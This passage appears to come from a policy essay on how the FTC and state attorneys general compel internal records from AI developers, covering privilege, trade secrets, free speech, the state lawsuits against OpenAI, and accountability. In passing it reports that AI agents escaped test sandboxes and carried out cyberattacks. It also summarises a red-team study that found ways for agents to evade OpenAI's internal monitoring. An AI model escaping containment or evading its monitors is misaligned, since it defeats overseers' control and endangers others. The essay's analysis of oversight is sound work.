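An AI developer would face the same question about its report on an agent that escaped its sandbox. If engineers use the report to repair the sandbox, or the law requires an incident report, the developer will struggle to show that it wrote the report for litigation. Companies argue that they need to examine their mistakes without creating evidence for the other side. That is a good reason to protect the lawyers' analysis, but a poor one to protect the only full account of what the agent did.

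The FTC also requires a company to list the documents it withholds and give its reasons, so staff can challenge a claim of privilege without seeing the document. Executives who testify can decline to answer if the answer could incriminate them, but a corporation has no such right.

### Trade secrets and users' conversations

US law has no general rule that lets a company withhold trade secrets from the FTC, including the training methods that developers keep secret so competitors can't copy them. The FTC Act bars the agency from publishing trade secrets, and courts usually consider that protection sufficient. For example, in its 2023 CID, the FTC told OpenAI to name its top ten customers or licensors. That list would be useful to OpenAI's rivals, but the FTC can read it without showing it to them.

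The objection is stronger when the copy would be dangerous. A file of prompts that reliably get a model to explain how to make a pathogen is a risk on any server, including the FTC's. A developer could reasonably ask FTC staff to read it on a company computer. OpenAI cited security when it refused to let Canada's privacy regulators examine its systems, though a supervised inspection might have addressed much of that concern.

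Users have the most to lose when a regulator asks for their conversations, but they take no part in the negotiation. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts what email and cloud storage providers can tell the government about their customers. The government generally needs a search warrant to get the contents of messages, and the FTC, as a civil agency, can't obtain one. It isn't settled whether the act covers chatbots, because their users write to the company's own software rather than to other people, as they would by email.

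The FTC avoided the question in its 2025 order by saying it was not seeking anything that the act prohibits companies from disclosing. It told companies covered by the act to withhold customers' communications "other than the content, records, and information specifically requested". That exception could be read as allowing what the first statement rules out, but the FTC invited companies to call before sending anything they were unsure about.

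A court can order a company to hand over users' conversations despite privacy objections. In November 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to news publishers that were suing it over copyright.

### Free speech

Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors the US media, has won the most important recent rulings against an FTC demand. In November 2023 it reported that advertisements had appeared next to antisemitic posts on X, and that X's owner, Elon Musk, had endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. In May 2025 the FTC sent Media Matters a 16-page CID with 20 categories of requests, which covered its editorial methods, budgets and communications with other groups. The FTC said it was investigating advertising boycotts, but the CID did not include the legally required explanation of the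 suspected violation.

Media Matters sued without waiting for the FTC to enforce the demand, claiming retaliation for its reporting. To win such a claim, a plaintiff must show that:

- the First Amendment protected what it said or did;
- the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking again;
- the speech caused the response.

The FTC disputed only the last of these at that stage. A district judge blocked the demand in August 2025, and in October the D.C. Circuit refused, 2–1, to suspend the judge's order. The majority cited Andrew Ferguson's promise, made before he became FTC chairman, to stand up to "the radical left", and insults that several of the agency's new senior staff had aimed at Media Matters. It also accepted that the demand was already doing harm, because other groups had stopped working with Media Matters and its editors had held back from reporting on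 FTC policy. This harm meant Media Matters could challenge the demand without waiting for the FTC to sue to enforce it.

The judges stressed that the facts were unusual and that courts start by presuming an agency acts in good faith. They never reached a final decision. They heard arguments on April 13, 2026, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026), and the FTC withdrew the demand three days later.

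The FTC said its settlement with three advertising agencies had resolved the matter. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026) reports that the FTC also dropped similar demands to NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, a British ratings service. Media Matters (2026) says that the FTC gave up to avoid losing, and that it agreed never to send Media Matters a substantially similar demand. NewsGuard is still in court. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that D.C. Circuit judges asked NewsGuard's lawyer in October 2026 what harm the FTC had caused.

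State subpoenas became easier to challenge on April 29, 2026. New Jersey's attorney general had demanded the names, phone numbers and employers of donors to First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a religious group that opposes abortion. The state wanted to ask a sample of donors whether they had mistakenly believed the centers provided abortions, according to Religion Clause's *Pregnancy Resource Center Has Standing to Challenge Subpoena for Donor Records* (2026).

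The Supreme Court held unanimously that the subpoena was already harming First Choice's freedom of association. The group could therefore sue in federal court before any state court had ordered it to comply. But the justices did not decide whether the subpoena was valid (Barnes & Thornburg, *Supreme Court Paves the Way for State Investigatory Subpoena Challenges*). King & Spalding expects the ruling to help recipients of civil investigative demands too (*Decision Analysis—First Choice Women’s Resource Centers v. Davenport*, 2026).

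AI developers could use these arguments to refuse demands for some records. A demand for a developer's private discussions with advocacy groups about AI laws would resemble the demands to Media Matters and First Choice, unlike a demand for its age-check tests.

A developer might also argue that its chatbot's replies are protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to accept this argument from Character.AI. Even if courts accept it, the FTC can still act against misleading commercial claims. When the Global Disinformation Index claimed a journalist's privilege, the FTC replied that licensing a list of risky websites to paying clients was commercial activity. The FTC could make the same argument about selling chatbot subscriptions.

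### Ted Cruz's case against the 2023 demand

Senator Ted Cruz combined several of these objections in the September 2023 letter on Senate Commerce Committee letterhead, which was drafted with help from ChatGPT. He mainly objected that Congress had not told the FTC to regulate AI.

The FTC has the stronger argument. Section 5 applies to most businesses regardless of what they sell, and selling chatbot subscriptions is commerce. Under *Morton Salt*, suspicion is enough to investigate, so the FTC doesn't need the evidence of a violation that Cruz demands.

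Cruz was also concerned about pressure on what chatbots say. The FTC had asked how OpenAI filtered or blocked its models' inputs and outputs. In his letter, Cruz asked whether companies would need such filters to comply with Section 5, and whether the agency would judge OpenAI by its use of "prebunking", which means warning people about false claims before they encounter them.

The FTC had a legitimate reason to ask about filters. If a company says it blocks false accusations against real people, investigators can't check that without knowing what its filters do. But the pressure Cruz described is real, because a company that has to explain why its chatbot gave a certain answer may block similar answers to avoid another inquiry, even though nobody ordered it to. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials can't coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing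 views the government dislikes. Asking about a chatbot's political answer isn't coercion by itself, but it might be if there is a threat of enforcement behind the question. Questions about invented crimes are easier for the FTC to defend than questions about "disinformation", because people could already sue over false accusations.

Cruz also objected that OpenAI had to "snitch on users" who had written prompts to get around ChatGPT's rules. The FTC could largely meet this objection by asking for the prompts without the users' names.

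### Confidentiality and the 2023 leak

A company that has to produce its records still has some control over who sees them. In its 2025 orders, the FTC promised ten days' notice before a disclosure, which gives a company time to ask a federal court to stop it.

The public can't use a freedom of information request to get what a company produces in response to a CID, but the FTC's promises of confidentiality have exceptions. The agency can give confidential records to Congress and use them in court, where the company can ask the judge to seal them. It can also share them with state and federal law enforcement agencies that promise to keep them confidential. So even if a developer negotiates hard with a state attorney general, the state may be able to get some of the same records from the FTC.

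These protections cover a company's answers, but the 2023 CID itself leaked. Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that starting with a leak "does not help build trust", as The National reported, and Cruz asked the FTC to identify the source. Both the agency and the company had the document, so the source was not necessarily someone at the FTC. The leak gave the public its first detailed look at what the agency was asking.

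### Anthropic's warning to investors

In its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic warned that its positions on AI safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as quoted by Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. It said officials might investigate it, apply rules to it selectively or treat it worse in government contracts. It also mentioned "targeted immigration or visa actions" against its staff, according to Rahman (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*.

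The filing lists the FTC's inquiry among the company's open disputes with Washington, along with a court case over the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. It doesn't name President Trump, who had mocked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a "perfect little angel" in September. Companies describe many risks in these filings, partly because investors can sue over ones they leave out, so the warning is better evidence of what Anthropic feared than of what the government intended.

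The FTC says it is investigating because of the risk AI may pose to consumers. Curi reports, from an unnamed source, that the agency is looking for possible violations of consumer protection law, and that Ferguson shares the view that companies shouldn't release unsafe AI systems.

So far the public evidence of retaliation is weaker than in the Media Matters case. OpenAI received its CID on the same day as Anthropic, and both companies had reported that their agents had escaped tests and carried out cyberattacks. But the FTC has named only Anthropic as receiving demands for testimony. To Curi, this focus appeared to confirm Anthropic's warning. To persuade a judge, Anthropic would probably need evidence that its statements about AI policy caused the FTC to act, such as the hostile remarks that helped Media Matters.

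### Can Washington stop the states?

Federal policy has not stopped state attorneys general from investigating AI developers. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened some states with the loss of broadband funding. But canceling a state law takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, not an executive order. The order also targets laws about AI, while state investigators can rely on general bans on deception that aren't specific to AI.

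Curi reports that the states sent OpenAI their 2026 subpoenas after the order, and that on October 14 a group of attorneys general sued the company for allegedly misleading users, including children, about its chatbot's safety.

Congress could restrict state inquiries directly, as it has done for banks. Under *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), federal law bars state attorneys general from sending their own investigative subpoenas to national banks, although they can still sue those banks to enforce some state laws. If Congress passed a similar law for AI, a state could still sue a developer but would have to decide whether to do so before seeing the developer's internal records.

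## Do these records make developers more accountable?

Handing over records isn't enough to make a company accountable. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines an actor as accountable if it has to explain and justify its conduct to a body (a "forum") that can ask questions, pass judgment and expose the actor to consequences.

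By this definition, a published system card makes a developer more transparent but not accountable, because no one is required to read it and the developer doesn't have to answer questions about it. The FTC qualifies as a forum because it can demand an explanation, ask follow-up questions and go to court.

A regulator can have the records and judge them correctly, but still not make the company fix its problems in time. This happened with Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023 with 31 unresolved supervisory findings against it, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review.

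### When a release record helps the regulator

Regulators can use internal records to test a company's public claims, show what it knew, find out who made the decisions, and design a remedy. How much the records help depends heavily on what the company said in public. The invented company, for example, released version 4 of its chatbot after the chatbot gave safe replies to 98.2% of test prompts about self-harm, below the company's own standard of 99%.

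| What the company's help page said | What the release record would do |
|---|---|
| "Every version meets our safety standard before release" | Contradict the claim directly |
| "We test every version on conversations about self-harm" | Show that the claim is literally true, though parents might assume the version had passed |
| "Version 4 scored 98.2%, short of our 99% target" | Confirm the claim |
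| "We care about your safety" | Very little, because the claim is too vague to test |

The first statement would make a good deception case. The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to mislead anyone, so the case could succeed even if the person who wrote the help page had never seen the test.

What a company knew matters more when a state seeks penalties. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation of its consumer protection law, and a violation is willful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. An email showing that the vice president of product had seen the failed score before approving the release would come close to proving willfulness. Without such evidence, the state would have to argue that someone in that job should have asked for the score.

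The same record could help the company against an unfairness claim, since it shows that someone weighed the filter's benefits against its wrong refusals. A judge is more likely to believe reasons written down before the release than reasons lawyers supply two years later. A competitor that ran no test wouldn't have to explain a failed score, but it would also lack evidence that it had acted carefully.

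The record also makes a narrow remedy possible. A regulator that knew about the rejected filter could ask the company to apply it to teenagers' accounts. Without that information, it would probably ask for a much less targeted change.

### What the FTC's inquiries have produced

The FTC has announced no complaint or settlement from its 2023 civil investigative demand to OpenAI, more than three years later. It may have found nothing worth pursuing, lost interest or made the work part of its current investigation. The public can't tell which, so the inquiry has produced very little visible accountability. OpenAI may have changed its practices because of the questions, but it would be hard to distinguish those changes from ones it made for other reasons.

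The 2025 orders to seven chatbot companies haven't led to a published report either. That isn't unusual for a 6(b) study.

| Subject of the study | Orders sent | First report | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data brokers | December 2012 | May 2014 | 17 |
| Internet providers and privacy | March 2019 | October 2021 | 31 |
| Social media and video streaming | December 2020 | September 2024 | 45 |
| Pharmacy benefit managers | June 2022 | July 2024 | 25 |
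| AI partnerships | January 2024 | January 2025 | 12 |

The median time from the FTC's orders to its report is 25 months, which would put a report on chatbots in October 2027. The social media report mostly described what companies had been doing in 2019 and 2020. A similar delay would matter more for chatbots, because OpenAI has gone from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 since the FTC sent the orders. A report in late 2027 could still be useful for understanding how companies make decisions, but parents couldn't use it to choose a chatbot.

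An investigation can affect a company before it concludes, though. The Next Web (2026) pointed out that OpenAI would have to disclose the multistate investigation in the prospectus for its stock market listing. Investors are another forum in Bovens's sense, since they can ask questions and refuse to buy. They care more about the company's legal costs than about its users, so they may lose interest in a harm that is unlikely to lead to a large penalty.

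### Florida's lawsuit

The states have moved faster than the FTC. On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. In its *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office accused five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman of negligence and of unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices. Florida alleges that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing that it gave dangerous advice, and that the company collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

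*AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) reports that Florida had been investigating OpenAI before it sued. But the state's factual allegations cite OpenAI's own web pages, news articles, academic studies and private lawsuits, and no records that the state had compelled OpenAI to produce. Florida says it has personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements. It makes all its other allegations "upon information and belief", the usual legal phrase for things a plaintiff thinks are true but can't yet prove.

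Phoenix Ikner killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. State prosecutors reviewed his conversations with ChatGPT before opening a criminal investigation of OpenAI, according to a news release from the Florida Attorney General's Office. Yet in its separate civil complaint, the state cites a lawsuit by a victim's widow as its source for the conversations. Florida may have chosen not to cite other records in order to protect the criminal case, so the footnotes don't prove that it had none.

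Several of the allegations are about things that only internal records could settle.

| Florida's allegation | Evidence in the complaint | Record that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI gave GPT-4o a week of safety testing when it needed months | An employee quoted in the press | The test plan and dated results |
| Altman overruled staff who wanted more time | No source | The release approval and messages about it |
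| OpenAI promised a safety team 20% of its computing power but gave it 1–2% | A *New Yorker* article | Records of how OpenAI allocated its computing power |
| ChatGPT has tens of thousands of users under 13 in Florida | No source | Complaints about young users, age-prediction results |
| OpenAI designed ChatGPT to prolong conversations | A *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations, users' stories | Plans to increase use, tests of new features |

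The *Post* found that ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That is good evidence of how the chatbot behaves, but it can't show whether OpenAI intended that behavior. It would be far better evidence of intent if OpenAI had tested a more agreeable version against a less agreeable one and chosen whichever kept users longer.

The allegations about children have a similar gap. Florida relies on the federal rule on children's privacy, so it has to show that OpenAI actually knew it was collecting children's data. Florida infers this from widespread reporting that preteens use chatbots, but OpenAI can reply that these reports don't identify which of its users are children. Complaints about particular accounts would be harder to dismiss, and in 2025 the FTC told companies to count them.

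Florida can argue part of its case without OpenAI's internal records. It quotes advertisements in which ChatGPT helps to run a farm and a family tamale business, and objects that they don't mention the chatbot can be wrong. A judge can compare those advertisements with published error rates.

Some of the best internal evidence in Florida's complaint became public because others forced its disclosure. The complaint cites a deposition of OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and news reports of testimony and diary entries from Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. It also quotes a 2023 message, made public by the *New Yorker*, in which OpenAI's general counsel was "confused where sam got that impression", after Altman had allegedly said that the legal team considered a safety review unnecessary. OpenAI might have withheld that message from a regulator as privileged, so a journalist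 may have obtained evidence that a subpoena would not have.

Florida asked the court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI on September 28. *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (Perry, 2026) reports that Attorney General James Uthmeier says OpenAI has admitted it can't regulate its own technology. Here too, the state is relying on the company's public statements.

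### The October lawsuits

On October 14, 2026, eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The states filed separately, but their complaints share lawyers and large identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states mainly claim that OpenAI said its products were safe when they were harmful. They also object to how OpenAI collects children's data, and Iowa has a separate claim over the company's tests of autonomous agents.

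The suits came four months after the multistate subpoena, but Bernard and Hendrix mention no subpoenaed records. The evidence they describe is public: OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face break-in, whistleblowers' accounts, and safeguards that are easy to get around. The states may still have used such records, but it seems that a state can build a case against OpenAI without them.

The records are still useful, because the states will have to prove what their complaints allege. If the cases survive early motions to dismiss, the states can use discovery, the court-supervised exchange of evidence, to demand many of the same documents. But by then they will already have committed to a legal theory and said what they want. Arkansas wants $10,000 per violation and a pause on advanced model testing, according to Stan (2026), in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT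 safety*. It might have asked for something more precise than a pause, such as separate logins or a stronger sandbox, if it had first seen how OpenAI ran the tests.

OpenAI's defense also depends on internal numbers. The company says that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). A small group could still use it much more than the average. The FTC's 2025 order asked for teenagers' usage percentiles, so the agency should have figures that would help to check this, and it can share them with the states.

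California sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Ten states now have cases against the company.

The states' case against Meta suggests what compelled records can add. A coalition of attorneys general announced an investigation of Instagram in November 2021, and 33 states sued together in October 2023. They quoted so many internal documents that much of the first public version of their complaint was blacked out. According to passages released later, Meta had received more than 1.1 million reports of users under 13 on Instagram since early 2019 and had disabled only a fraction of those accounts. Florida's complaint lacks this kind of evidence of what a company knew.

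Levy reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement and stronger protections for children, which ended a trial and resolved claims by nearly every state. It is hard to say how much the records contributed, because Meta also faced testimony, bad publicity and documents that a former employee had leaked before the investigation began. The process took almost five years.

### What companies publish voluntarily

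If developers voluntarily published good records, regulators would need to demand fewer of them. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much developers publish. For the 2025 edition, the researchers scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses how it got its training data or how many people use its model. Some companies wrote reports for the index, and the researchers gathered the information themselves for companies that didn't take part.

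The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the drop probably comes from new and more demanding indicators, so it doesn't show that companies became a third less open. The range of scores is more informative, from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM. IBM sells mainly to businesses and faces less risk of lawsuits involving teenagers, but its score makes it harder for other companies to argue that this much disclosure is impossible.

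Companies scored lowest on training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release, all of which regulators also ask about. The index measures only whether a company disclosed something, so a developer could score 100 even if its disclosures were false or its model was dangerous.

Companies also fall short of their own promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang and colleagues scored the public behavior of 16 companies against eight commitments from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%. This score may be low partly because a company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it in public.

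A legal duty doesn't guarantee better results. Since 2023, New York City has required employers who use certain automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because each employer largely decides whether its tool is covered. Developers have similar freedom to decide what counts as a "substantial" modification under California's rules, or a "material" change in an answer to the FTC.

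California's SB 53 had an early test in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group said the company's published framework required extra safeguards against misalignment at that level. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that it didn't believe this one could. The group could make the accusation only because the framework and the system card were public, but those documents didn't contain enough for anyone outside the company to settle the dispute.

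### What METR found with deeper access

Two reviews by METR show how much more an outsider can learn with better access. In the first, published on October 20, 2026, METR examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. (A misaligned model pursues goals its developer didn't intend.) METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do that much damage rather than because of safeguards or alignment training.

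The difference matters because models keep becoming more capable. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The second review, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, appeared two days later. One researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI used to monitor its own agents, and found several ways for an agent to evade it. They also learned that when they started, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error and may act in ways nobody planned.

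A regulator could have asked for OpenAI's monitoring policy and received an accurate document without learning any of this. A document can show that a monitor exists, but someone usually has to attack the monitor to find out whether it works. OpenAI has since said that it monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The review may have prompted this, though the Hugging Face break-in had already given the company a strong reason to do it.

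METR only partly meets Bovens's definition of a forum. It can ask questions and pass judgment, but it can't impose penalties, and it depends on companies for access. Regulators have strong legal powers but usually much less experience testing models. The EU's AI Office can combine legal powers with testing experience by appointing independent experts to carry out an evaluation.

### Can paperwork replace safety work?

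The legal scholar Ari Ezra Waldman argues in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) that companies' privacy records have become symbols of compliance. Based partly on interviews with privacy professionals, Waldman describes companies that produce policies, assessments and training records while their engineers go on designing products much as before. Courts and regulators may then treat these records as proof that the company is following the law.

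A regulator can have a company's records on file and still miss a serious privacy failure, as the FTC did with Facebook. Under a 2012 settlement, the FTC required Facebook to get an outside assessment of its privacy program every two years. The accounting firm PwC found that the program had worked effectively from February 2015 to February 2017. During that time, Facebook learned that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data about its users, which turned out to involve up to 87 million people.

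*Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2011) provides evidence on the other side, from interviews with chief privacy officers whom others in the field considered leaders. They said that the FTC's broad, unpredictable enforcement and laws requiring companies to announce data breaches had given them more influence inside their companies. A checklist wasn't enough protection, because the FTC could object to a practice that no rule mentioned. Leading officers may be unusually conscientious, so the study is better evidence of what is possible than of what is typical.

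I think the two findings fit together.

Paperwork tends to replace safety work when a company writes it for the regulator and nobody checks it against anything else. Records that engineers need anyway, such as test results, version histories and alerts, are harder to fake. The FTC's 2025 order covers both kinds by requiring companies to produce many of the underlying documents along with their written descriptions.

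### Will staff stop writing things down?

This objection has stronger evidence. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others who deal with data breaches. It found that lawyers often run the response to a breach to keep documents out of later lawsuits. They frequently tell investigators not to recommend improvements, and strictly limit who inside the company can see the findings. As a result, the engineers who have to fix the system may never read the best account of what went wrong.

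AI developers have the same incentive to avoid written records. If an engineer's emailed warning could appear in complaints by ten states, a cautious lawyer will suggest raising such concerns by phone instead.

A legal duty to keep records helps in part, because a missing record is then a violation in itself. The duty works better for test scores than for engineers' doubts, because no law can make engineers write those down. Companies also have their own reasons to keep records. The invented company couldn't defend its decision about the filter without the test results, and OpenAI couldn't have linked its agents to Hugging Face if staff had deleted the files they found.

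Some disclosures are protected in other industries. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others in aviation, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. US banks can give privileged documents to their supervisors without losing the privilege against anyone else. An AI developer has no equally clear protection when it gives privileged documents to the FTC, so its lawyers have good reason to withhold them.

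Evidence that a regulator promises not to use can't help the people who were harmed, so these protections are easier to justify for near misses than for cases in which someone died.

### Can agencies understand what they receive?

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, had plenty of information about Bernard Madoff's fraud. Its inspector general reported in 2009 that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008 and examined or investigated his business several times. Inexperienced staff caught Madoff in contradictions but accepted his explanations. They never asked an outside party to confirm that the trades had taken place, which would have exposed the fraud quickly.

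FTC staff could make the same mistake with a developer's safety tests. The agency had roughly 1,300 employees in 2024 for all its work on competition and consumer protection. The volume of records is also a problem. A lawyer reading 50 pages an hour would need about five months of full-time work to review the 41,000 pages NewsGuard says it produced, and a large AI developer could easily produce far more.

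Agencies can hire outside experts, and the eight states that sued in October saved effort by sharing lawyers. Agencies can also ask for records that are easier to check. A lawyer learns little from a test score but can read a sample of 50 conversations that the company marked as safe without an engineer's help, and a psychiatrist could judge whether the replies to suicidal users really were safe.

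Banking provides some evidence that skilled attention works. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get more of the supervisors' time, with similar banks that rank lower in their own districts. The banks that got more attention held less risky loans and had more stable results, and they didn't grow more slowly or earn less. But bank supervisors return every year and can check whether last year's problem has been fixed, while the FTC's 2025 order required one report from each company, with no follow-up.
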